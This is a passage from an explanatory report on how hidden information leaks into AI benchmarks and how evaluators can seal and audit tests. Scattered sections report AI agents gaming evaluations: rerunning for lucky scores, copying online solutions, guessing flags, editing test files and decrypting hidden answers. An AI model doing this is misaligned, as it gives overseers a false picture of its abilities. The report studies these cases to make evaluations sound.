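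*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship program, applied the same safeguard. Agents submitted trained models, and a separate evaluator ran them on test items the agents never saw. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the confirmed cases involved extracting individual labels. Withholding the test items therefore seems to help against extraction, but it can't prevent an agent from selecting a lucky result.

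### A test set scored once

The most reliable protection against both is a final test set that gives no feedback while the agents work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the test data isn't on the agents' machine, and the operator runs the final evaluation only after the agents have finished. By contrast, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tells agents to submit to the official scorer "early and often", and judges each run by its best submission. Frequent scores help researchers study how agents improve, but the best of many scores tends to overstate how good the final method is.

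*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* counts tuning on visible scores as misleading only if there is evidence that the agent fitted its answers directly to the graded labels or used a shortcut to inflate the score. This separates label extraction from ordinary tuning, but picking seeds is harder to classify because it raises the reported score above the method's true performance without targeting any label. Evaluators don't have to classify it if they use a separate final test, since a lucky seed has no advantage on new items.

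The final ranking should use only items for which the server never reported a score, as Whitehill recommends. In the second stage of the contest he entered, Kaggle enlarged the test set, but the original 512 images still made up about a quarter of it. Whitehill gave equal probabilities to all three categories for every new image and fell from near the top to 225th. Even without a working classifier, he was still ahead of almost three quarters of the participants.

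A final test also has to be large, especially for PGR. With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013.

With a gap of 0.1 between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling, the 95 percent confidence interval for the PGR is about ±0.25, even if both values are known exactly. This is precise enough to distinguish 0.97 from 0.23, but not to rank the agents' best methods. Reducing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 25,000 items.

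A hidden test set can no longer serve as a final test of a method once researchers have used its results to choose that method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept one benchmark hidden from their agents, then used it to decide which of the leading methods to study further. They therefore treat the benchmark as a validation set for that choice, and test the chosen method on simulated conversations that weren't used in the selection.

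## Simulators and game scaffolds that supply part of the answer

A scoring server can do its job with a single reply at the end. A simulator has to respond to everything the tested system does, and to respond correctly it has to contain what the test is hiding. In the invented-physics tests, for example, the program behind each world applies the hidden law every time the model runs an experiment. In general, a simulator computes

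(s′, o) = f(s, a).

Here *s* is the current state of the simulated world, *a* is the tested system's action, *f* is the rule, *s′* is the next state and *o* is what the system is allowed to observe. A test may withhold the state, the rule or both, but the simulator needs both. A leak occurs if the system learns the state or the rule other than through the observation, such as by reading the simulator's memory, or if the observation contains more than the action should have revealed.

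### Memorized Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play games written for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The original version was deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always produced the same game. A program could therefore search for a high-scoring sequence and then repeat it without observing the game.

Games in the Arcade Learning Environment could be replayed identically, which gave programs advance information about events that the designers wanted players to react to as they happened. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) examined a program that exploited this, called the Brute, and cited earlier work in which memorized action sequences reached the best scores of the time without using the screen.

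Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as the standard remedy. At each step, there is a fixed probability that the game repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a probability of 0.25. With that setting, the chance that 20 changes of action in a row all take effect on time is

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003.

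A memorized sequence soon falls out of step with the game, while a program that watches the screen can adjust.

Programs that do respond to the screen lose much less of their score to sticky actions. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, compared two learning methods, DQN and the newer Rainbow, with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores, although Rainbow did better with them on Space Invaders. Rainbow scored higher than DQN either way.

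### Restoring saved games

Simulators can also save a game and return to it later, which people playing on the original console couldn't do. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a program that kept an archive of the game states it had reached. It repeatedly restored one and tried random actions from there, so it didn't have to survive a dangerous stretch again to explore what came after it. Once it had found high-scoring sequences of actions, a second phase trained a neural network to achieve similar results despite random disturbances.

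The main targets were Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where a player has to make many precise moves before scoring anything. To help some versions of the program, programmers also wrote game-specific code that extracted facts such as the character's position and current room from the screen. These versions used those facts to decide which situations were new.

Other researchers objected to comparing Go-Explore with earlier methods. Go-Explore returned to earlier moments by restoring saved states, which a robot in the real world can't do, and it trained partly without the randomness that many competing programs had dealt with throughout their training. In response, *First return, then explore* (2020) presented a version that doesn't restore saved states but trains a network to travel back to a chosen situation using the ordinary controls.

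| Method | Restores saved states in training | Game-specific help | Montezuma's Revenge, points | Pitfall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | No | 0 | −286 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | No | 43,763 | |
| Go-Explore | Yes | Yes | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

When both versions of the program had game-specific help, the one that restored saved states scored almost seven times as much as the one that did not on Montezuma's Revenge, and three times as much on Pitfall. The versions differ in other ways too, so restoring may not explain the whole gap. The version that did not restore states still beat earlier methods and average human players. On Montezuma's Revenge, game-specific help made a larger difference than restoring, raising the score about fifteenfold.

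Go-Explore's final network earned its 2019 scores in tests with sticky actions, but those scores don't show how well Go-Explore explored compared with methods that lacked saved states. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* reports 11,618 points on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions throughout training, about a quarter of Go-Explore's score without game-specific help. Some of that gap comes from better exploration and some from the saved states, but the two scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

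### Simulated customers

In many newer tests, the simulator is another language model playing a person. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the simulated customer receives instructions describing what the customer wants. The agent has a database, company policies and tools, and must learn the rest by talking to the customer. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state and its replies contain the required information.

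Unlike an Atari simulator, which returns only a picture, a language model simulating a user has all its instructions in view when it replies and may volunteer information that nobody asked for. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes the difficulty of giving the simulated user enough information for a realistic conversation without letting it make the task trivial. The benchmark's main challenge is working out the user's preferences, so its designers built a simulated user that doesn't reveal them. If an agent asks for more information, the user can give only answers written in advance.

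*UserProxyBench* (2026) measured how such failures affect scores. It used the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average pass rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent, a spread large enough to reorder many leaderboards.

Premature disclosure was the simulated customers' most common failure. Its effect on the agent's pass rate was small and inconsistent, although it would be expected to help the agent. The study compared conversations with and without the failure for each combination of customer model and task type. On average, the pass rate was 4.3 points lower when the customer disclosed something too early, but the median effect was a gain of 3.3 points. When customers strayed from their assigned goal, the pass rate fell by 52 points.

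One explanation is that customers mostly disclosed things the agent would have asked for anyway, such as an order number. The hard part of a customer-service task is often applying the company's policies, and knowing the order number early doesn't help with that. A customer who makes several requests at once may even confuse the agent. The comparison is also uncontrolled, so customers may have disclosed more in conversations that were already going badly. Rerunning the same tasks with a customer that waits to be asked would give a better estimate.

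*UserProxyBench* also scored the customers' conduct, and the customer failed this check in 24.4 percent of the conversations that the agent passed. The agent passed 94.7 percent of telecom tasks with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, so its results alone gave evaluators no reason to prefer one customer to the other. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.474 for conduct, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.737.

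Estimates of how often simulated customers make mistakes vary widely. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, two people reviewed each of a set of conversations and found error rates of 40 percent for retail, 47 percent for airline and 16 percent for telecom tasks. The rates for critical errors, which prevent the agent from completing the task, were 12, 13 and 6 percent. The reviewers classed the rest as benign. These figures cover errors of every kind, and the categories are poorly suited to finding leaks. A customer who gives away the solution doesn't prevent the agent from completing the task, so the leak would count as benign.

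At the other extreme, *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports only four incorrect replies out of 312, or 1.3 percent. Part of the difference is the unit of counting. If 1.3 percent of replies are wrong and a conversation has ten of them, the share of conversations with at least one error is about

1 − 0.987¹⁰ ≈ 0.12.

The reviewers for *AppWorld-UL* also asked whether a person with the same knowledge would have replied similarly. Some early disclosures would pass that test, because talkative people volunteer information too.

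*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines how much a simulated user would realistically disclose by having people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent and scoring.

### Simulated patients

In a simulated medical interview that withholds the diagnosis, a single sentence from the patient or examiner can reveal the entire answer. *ClinDEF* (2025), in which the tested model plays the doctor, had five clinicians check 200 simulated cases for places where the patient or examiner directly disclosed the diagnosis before the doctor reached it. They found no such leak in 99 percent of cases. Even if every leak had turned a failure into a success, the score would have risen by only about one percentage point.

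That check covers only direct disclosure. A simulated patient who recites every relevant symptom in the first reply spares the doctor much of the work of diagnosis, even without naming the disease. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on psychiatric interviews, calls unprompted oversharing a documented problem with simulated patients. Its simulated patients were meant to disclose evidence in response to relevant questions, and not to present what only a clinician would know as their own knowledge. The questionnaire for *VeriSim* (2026) likewise asks reviewers whether the patient revealed the diagnosis or "physician-only info".

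*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simulator that discloses information in fixed stages. No matter how the doctor opens the conversation, the simulator first releases only the patient's basic details and main complaint. The medical history, physical examination and test results stay hidden until the doctor asks for them. If the doctor requests a test that isn't in the record, the simulator replies that nobody has performed it yet.

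A simulator that returns results only for tests in a real patient's medical record may leak part of the diagnosis. The record contains the tests that the patient's doctors ordered, often because they had begun to suspect the right disease. If a request for an unusual test returns a result, the model can infer that the doctors suspected something similar. Inventing plausible normal results for the missing tests would leak less, but the simulator would then be making up medical facts.

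Hindsight can also enter when designers write the case. Someone who summarizes a hospital stay after the diagnosis is known tends to keep the details that turned out to matter. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audits both simulators and case construction. It reproduces a leakage filter from the DiagGym system, which uses a language model to reject case summaries that directly state the diagnosis. A summary that omits the disease's name and lists only its typical signs would pass this filter.

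The audit also has a language model choose the most likely group of diagnoses from the case information alone. This can show how much of the answer the doctor has before asking anything. A high score doesn't prove a leak, because some patients arrive with an obvious condition. The fair comparison is with what the hospital knew when the patient arrived.

Unlike a physics simulator, a simulated patient doesn't need the main piece of withheld information, the diagnosis, because it can answer a doctor's questions from symptoms, a history and a manner of speaking. Leaving the diagnosis out of the patient's instructions removes the most direct leak, although the model playing the patient may still recognize the disease and name it.

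### Pokémon scaffolds

A scaffold can also do part of the work that a test is meant to measure. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 game in which the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and wins eight badges before the final battles. The model won three badges. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game. Joel Zhang, a software engineer who didn't work for Google, built Gemini's scaffold.

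| Help | Claude's scaffold | Gemini's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Data read from game memory | The character's location, its creatures and similar facts | Similar facts, and a text map of explored areas that labels each tile |
| Navigation | A tool that walks to a chosen point on the current screen | A sub-agent that plans longer routes over the map |
| Notes | A file of notes that Claude edits, and summaries of earlier play | Regular summaries and a list of current goals |
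| Specialized sub-agents | None | One for finding routes and one for boulder puzzles |

The map probably mattered most. Claude often misread screenshots and walked into walls or missed exits. Gemini could read in text which tiles were walls, doors or water, which turned much of a visual problem into a planning problem. The sub-agents were copies of Gemini with their own instructions, and the boulder specialist's instructions explained how boulders move. Gemini finished the game with this help, which doesn't show that it was a better player than Claude, because nobody had run either model to the end of the game in the other's scaffold.

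Zhang also changed the scaffold during the first run, in response to problems he saw. That run took 813 hours, according to Google's technical report for Gemini 2.5. A second run with a fixed scaffold took about half as long. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and information.

Little of this help was strictly a leak. A text map of places the character has already visited shows only what a careful player could have drawn, whereas a map of unexplored caves would reveal part of the hidden state. Both models had also seen information about the game in training, because the internet is full of Pokémon guides. That information sometimes misled Gemini, which spent many hours looking for a cup of tea that the player needs in a later remake but not in the original.

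More recent runs use less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, the remake of Red, with a vision-only scaffold. Finishing this way is stronger evidence of the model's own skill than finishing with map data.

### What ARC-AGI-3 withholds

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, released a set of small games for which no guides existed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes their design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and the designers don't publish their informal names for the games, since a name could be a hint.

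The set has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 unpublished ones. Half of the unpublished games form a "semi-private" set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. Testing these models means sending the games to their owners, so the foundation requires the owners not to retain the data. It also leaves web search off because a model's search queries could expose the games to the web.

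The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person it's compared with gets a quarter of the credit, so using actions to rediscover a rule lowers its score sharply. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

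The foundation's original policy was to publish official scores with only a minimal scaffold. Every model received no tools and the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should win. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence without any that people had built into a scaffold. As an extreme example of such human input, it released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human solutions.

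It also hired researchers to build general scaffolds while looking at only three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the others. On a variant of one game, one of these scaffolds raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the same model scored 0 percent with and without it. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the scaffold did carry over to one of them. The foundation concluded that gains from engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games, but the result is better evidence that such gains are unpredictable, and that the model could perceive the games well enough to play them.

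### Memory in the standard set-up

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official set-up, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent, was holding back its models for reasons unrelated to the games. OpenAI found that the set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves with brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest part.

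OpenAI switched on two general settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

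OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it ran this test itself on the public games, which are easy to study. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that official scores use one standardized method, with no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

The foundation then tested both approaches on GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to write, and a "Provider Adapter" set-up, which retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The reported scores are for the semi-private games.

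| Reasoning effort | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The foundation's headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Effort hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal in the standard set-up, which suggests that much of the extra reasoning there went into recovering or writing down what the model had already worked out.

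GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent in the standard set-up.

### Whether the adaptation was a leak

According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the adapter consists of context-management features that the model's provider designed, such as the retained reasoning and compaction that OpenAI had asked for. The adapter doesn't contain the games' rules or goals, or any strategy for playing them. The 29.7-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore not evidence of a leak.

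The condition for a sealed test gives the same result, because the model's earlier reasoning depends on the games only through observations it has already received, which are permitted replies. Scaffolds written for particular kinds of games are different, because the people who wrote them had studied some of the games and could pass on what they had learned.

The comparison with people also supports using the adapter, since human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard set-up took that memory away from the models, although the test was meant to withhold the instructions and goals. The 100 percent figure is probably the better measure of how well GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. But ARC Prize doesn't treat such scores as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite endings.

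The standard score is still worth reporting because it shows how well a model decides what to write down, and the foundation believes that a generally intelligent system should manage with those notes. The standard set-up is also easier to inspect. Retained reasoning stays hidden on the provider's computers, so outsiders have to trust the provider that it contains only the model's own earlier thinking. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly notes that a model could be using tools behind the provider's interface without the testers knowing.

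Giving a model tools would change what the test measures more than giving it memory does. ARC Prize separately ran GPT-6 Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. The model built its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Because the model wrote these solvers itself, they reflect its understanding of the game. But the computer then did the searching, and human testers had neither a computer nor a notepad. ARC Prize treats such scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

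Mixing scores from different set-ups can do more harm than either set-up alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9 percent score. The headline overstates the scaffold's role, since the scaffold supplied memory but no solutions, but readers needed to know both scores.

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the set-up. It lists GPT-5.6's standard score of 7.78 percent in July and GPT-6's score of 99.95 percent with the adapter in September. In the standard set-up, the score still rose substantially, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

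The set-up also changes which model ranks first. The page lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. In the standard set-up, Faisal reports 81.2 percent for Fable 5.2 and 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

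## What the cases share, and when outside help is a leak

The seven groups of tests withheld different information. Some of the tested systems had to look for it, while others received it without trying.

| Test | Withheld | Channel | Sought or received | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing old bugs | The published fix | The web and the repository's history | Mostly sought | Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 14.1 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro in a sealed run |
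| Answering questions with web search | The benchmark's answers | Online copies of the questions and answers | Both | Blocking leaks lowered five models' BrowseComp scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points |
| Forecasting past events | What happened later | Pages changed after the cutoff date | Received | Average Brier score of 0.108 with leaking pages and 0.242 with clean ones |
| Discovery from old text | Later knowledge | Misdated documents, and modern models used in training | Received | talkie recalled 0.9 percent of later events, with an unknown effect on discovery |
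| Recalling removed knowledge | Facts erased from the model | Search tools and databases | Sought | Unlearning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 29.9 points without tools and 0.7 with them |
| Predicting hidden labels | The true labels | Scores from the server | Sought | Nobody has separated the leak from the agents' real progress |
| Simulated games and customers | Facts to find out by playing or asking | Saved games and talkative customers | Received | Probably large for saved games, small and inconsistent for customers |

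The studies used different units, and some chose questions where a leak was likely, so the table can't show which kind of leak is worst.

### The route the designers had in mind

In most of these tests, the designers blocked one route to the withheld information, but it leaked through another. SWE-bench's maintainers reset the visible files but left later commits in a hidden folder. BrowseComp's designers encrypted the answers but also published the means to decrypt them. Anthropic's researchers removed the labels from the agents' sandboxes, but the scoring server still used those labels to calculate its replies.

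Designers can usually list the places where an answer is stored, but it is much harder to list everything that depends on the answer, such as a score, the order of search results or a modern model's preference between two explanations. Checks for leaks have the same weakness. Luo and colleagues tested their 1913 model for knowledge of later events, but warn that it may also have absorbed later social values, which their tests would not detect.

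One sensible response is to claim only what the safeguard covers. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rederive scientific findings from frozen data, claims only "protocol-level blindness". Its procedure shows that the original conclusions never entered the agent's workspace, but not that the papers were absent from the model's training data.

The pattern arises partly because researchers write a paper when they find a leak and have less to report when a safeguard works. These cases therefore don't show that safeguards usually fail. For example, when Anthropic's later agents had to submit trained models instead of answers, the researchers confirmed no cases of label extraction.

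### Leaks that grow with ability

Some leaks happen only when the agent is capable enough to exploit them. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, where competitors have to find a secret string called a flag. People often publish walkthroughs after the competition. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet to solve a task, and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models it checked, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The number of attempts varied between models, so the difference between three and one means little.

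Trying to cheat was much more common than succeeding. All 14 models in another of CAISI's checks tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and no guess was right. More capable models may also be more willing to cheat. In an experiment that NIST cites, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating, and found that more capable models generally cheated more often.

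How much an agent exploits a leak also depends on its persistence. In Cursor's tests of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, the difference between the open and sealed runs was 5.2 points at low reasoning effort, about 4 points at medium and high, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest settings, so the trend isn't smooth. Jain also notes that GPT models generally had smaller differences and didn't show the same rise in newer versions. Ability therefore doesn't fully predict how much an agent will exploit a leak.

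A test that is sealed well enough for current agents may leak for later ones, even if nobody changes the test, so evaluators can't rely on a check they made with an older model.

### Leaks that any model can receive

Information can also leak to a model that only reads its input. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of rival scientific explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which one was a reinterpretation. The model was right 87 percent of the time when the questions used the real names, but only 48 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, when the names were replaced. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the history instead of judging the explanations.

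Recall may not be the whole explanation, because the names may also have hinted at the answer. The researchers constructed two of the five pairs themselves, so the model presumably hadn't read about them, but the names still raised its accuracy on those pairs from 25 to 83 percent. For the relativity pair, the model was right every time with or without names, perhaps because it recognized the episode. In either case, the clue was in the question, so blocking web access would not have removed it.

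A leak of this kind can inflate every model's score without changing the ranking. It may also change the ranking, because models differ in how much they gain from a clue. For example, a famous name helps with recall only if the model knows the history behind it.

### The case for letting models look things up

Finding an existing answer is a useful skill. If a later version of a library already fixes a bug, a good programmer installs it or copies the fix, and most employers would prefer that to paying for a new one. One can therefore object that a sealed test handicaps the agent artificially. On this view, an agent that finds the fix has done the job, and the sealed score measures performance under conditions that few users would choose.

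This objection holds for some tests. Jain, who reported Cursor's findings on retrieved fixes, doesn't want every evaluation to remove web access or repository history, because some are meant to test how well agents use the context of a real codebase. Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents mainly on tasks designed for searching, since people use these agents to find current information and write research reports.

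People usually read a bug-fixing score as evidence of how well an agent can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A company that runs an agent on its own private code can't expect to find the fix on GitHub. Opus 4.8 Max's 73 percent in the sealed run better predicts how it would do on that code than its 87 percent in the open run, even though the sealed run also removed some legitimate help.

### What the score is evidence for

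Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They need the idea because they can't directly observe traits such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the target ability.

Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent presented evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Without a definition of the ability a score represents, readers can't tell which kinds of help would invalidate the score.

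Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular benchmark. He suggests that combining many benchmarks should improve the estimate, even if each has problems. This works for independent errors, such as random mistakes in an answer key, but less well for leaks, which mostly push scores up. An agent that is good at finding published answers could gain on many public benchmarks at once, and this might appear in a statistical model as a general ability.

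A score supports a claim about how a system would perform in a particular situation. Help during the test is a leak if the system would not have that help in that situation. CAISI judges solution contamination in a similar way, partly by what would be available in the realistic setting the test is meant to imitate. In the condition for a sealed test, I(W; O | X, R) = 0, the situation determines what belongs in *X*, the permitted information.

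This standard applies to each piece of information a tool provides, so it can't be used to allow or forbid a whole tool. A programmer working on a new bug can use a search engine, but it can't return a fix that nobody has written. When the bug is old, the same search engine returns the fix as well as ordinary documentation. Evaluators then have to either leave the leak open or remove legitimate help. New or private tasks largely avoid this problem, and Jain prefers them because agents can keep the tools they would use at work.

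A weakness of the standard is that almost any leak is acceptable in some situation. After an agent has copied a fix, its developer can say that the test was always meant to measure research skills. Evaluators therefore need to describe the intended situation before they see the scores.

### Four hard examples

Programmers read package documentation, so an agent in a realistic programming test should have it too. But documentation for a later version may describe the fix the agent is supposed to write in its list of changes. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, which removes both kinds of documentation. This makes it safer to interpret the score as a measure of unaided repair, but the score may understate what the agent could do with documentation.

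A forum answer to a similar bug is legitimate help if someone facing the bug when it was new could also have found it. An answer written later that quotes the official fix is a leak. The date doesn't settle every case, since a later answer about an unrelated project may contain the same idea. People have also discussed old bugs in popular projects for years, so even the permitted pages may offer more help than an agent would find for a new bug in a private project.

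**A calculator in an arithmetic test.** A calculator would invalidate a test of mental arithmetic, even though it contains no secret answers, because it does the work the test is meant to measure. The designers of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, wanted to measure reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator to keep arithmetic mistakes from obscuring how well it reasoned. Bean and colleagues would build the calculation into the scoring, so that scores don't depend on whether an evaluator provides a calculator.

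Taking the calculator away doesn't guarantee a good test of arithmetic, either. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle larger ones.

An agent working on a supposedly open problem should be able to search the literature, as mathematicians and scientists do before they start. If it finds a complete solution in a forgotten paper, that is a useful result, and there has been no leak if the claim is that the agent can settle questions its users believe are open. But the result doesn't count towards a claim that the agent can solve problems nobody has solved, because someone had already solved this one.

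*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an idea isn't new just because the evaluator hasn't seen it. It recommends checking papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources the model could use. Finding parts of the idea in the literature doesn't rule out a discovery, because an agent can make one by combining known results in a way nobody had recognized.

A correct answer doesn't prove a leak. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) instructs its judge model to report a leak only if the response contains the exact name of something released after the cutoff date that the tested model couldn't have invented independently. Correct predictions and methods that happen to match the later paper don't count as leaks. This rule avoids penalizing real insight, but it would also miss a leak if the model remembered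 the later method and described it without naming it.

### When sealing hides a danger

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need to know what a model can do with good tools. A criminal could give it a search engine, a command line and a better scaffold, so a test without them measures a weaker system than the criminal would have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, for example through further training or better prompts. It acknowledges that there is no clear point to stop, because further improvement is always possible.

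Developers recognize the problem but don't always show that they have dealt with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's commitment to use tools and further training to avoid underestimating its models. The developer didn't explain why these efforts would match a real attacker's.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds, since an unknown prompt or scaffold could bring out more. Leaks complicate this. Let *A* be the score the system would get in the situation of concern, *u* the points it loses because the test lacks tools or good prompts, and *l* the points it gains from leaks. The measured score is

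S = A − u + l.

It is a lower bound on *A* only if *l* is no larger than *u*, and evaluators rarely know either value. The two errors can cancel out, so a badly designed test can give about the right number.

The purpose of the test again determines what to withhold. Someone attacking an unfamiliar system would have manuals, software packages and general hacking guides, but no walkthrough for that system. CAISI's new policy for cybersecurity tests is close to these conditions, since it lets agents install packages and visit approved websites.

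Publicly known security flaws are a harder case. In CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit such flaws, and CAISI's rules let them inspect the affected program's source code but not look up detailed analyses or exploit code. These rules suit a claim about whether a model can develop an attack from a short description. But the results may understate what a criminal could do with the model against an unpatched server, because the criminal can look up exploit code.

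Test findings can also become incomplete after deployment, because a system may later acquire new tools or responsibilities, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. A low score from a sealed test is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Leaks without misconduct

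A model can invalidate a test without breaking any instruction. CAISI hadn't told the models not to look up Cybench walkthroughs, so GPT-5 broke no stated rule when it downloaded one. The result still doesn't show whether GPT-5 could have found the flag by itself.

A model can also break a rule and still earn a valid score. CAISI's earlier instructions for CVE-Bench forbade models from looking up any additional information about the flaw, although the evaluators thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do. A model that did so arguably broke the rule, but its score would have been valid. CAISI also counted eight instances of misconduct in which OpenAI's o4-mini edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits had no effect because the scoring system restored the files before grading.

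Unclear rules can also distort comparisons between models. NIST warns that if one model follows a strict reading of an ambiguous instruction and another exploits the ambiguity, their scores partly reflect that difference.

When a run looks suspicious, evaluators have to decide separately whether the score is valid and whether the model misbehaved. After Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answers, Anthropic corrected the score but did not treat the behavior as an alignment failure.

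How evaluators correct for a leak also affects the score. NIST suggests that if models often break the rules, evaluators could automatically mark the affected attempts as failures. That discourages cheating, but it can understate a model's ability, since the model may be able to succeed without the leak. Opus 4.6 did so on most of its affected problems.

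## How to audit the channels of an evaluation

Evaluators discovered several of these leaks only after publishing scores. An audit before the scored run can catch many of them. The seven steps below use one invented evaluation as an example.

Suppose a company that runs an online shop wants to know whether an agent can work out why the shop has failed. The company picks 40 past failures, such as an afternoon when customers couldn't pay. Its engineers eventually identified the cause of each one in an incident report. For each failure, the agent gets the shop's activity records up to the moment the engineers started work on it, and the program code as it stood then. The agent can experiment on a simulated copy of the shop and submit up to three answers. The grader replies only "right" or "wrong".

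### 1. Write down the withheld information and the claim

The company wants to claim that the agent could diagnose a new failure before anyone has explained it. Writing only "the incident reports are withheld" would cover just one place where the answer is stored. The withheld information also includes the code change that fixed the fault and anything else people wrote or changed because they had learned the cause. The permitted information is what an engineer on duty that afternoon could have had, including public documentation.

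NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which evaluators approve the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start work with the model. The company would write the sentence it hopes to publish, with a blank for the score.

### 2. List the channels

The simplest way to make the list is to start from the answer. The company writes down every person who knows the cause, every file or program that contains it, and anyone or anything else that has changed because of it, then traces where each one's output goes. If the company started from the agent's tools instead, it would probably miss the search ranking and the engineer in this table.

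| Channel | Possible leak in the shop test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company described six of the failures on its public blog | Score those six separately |
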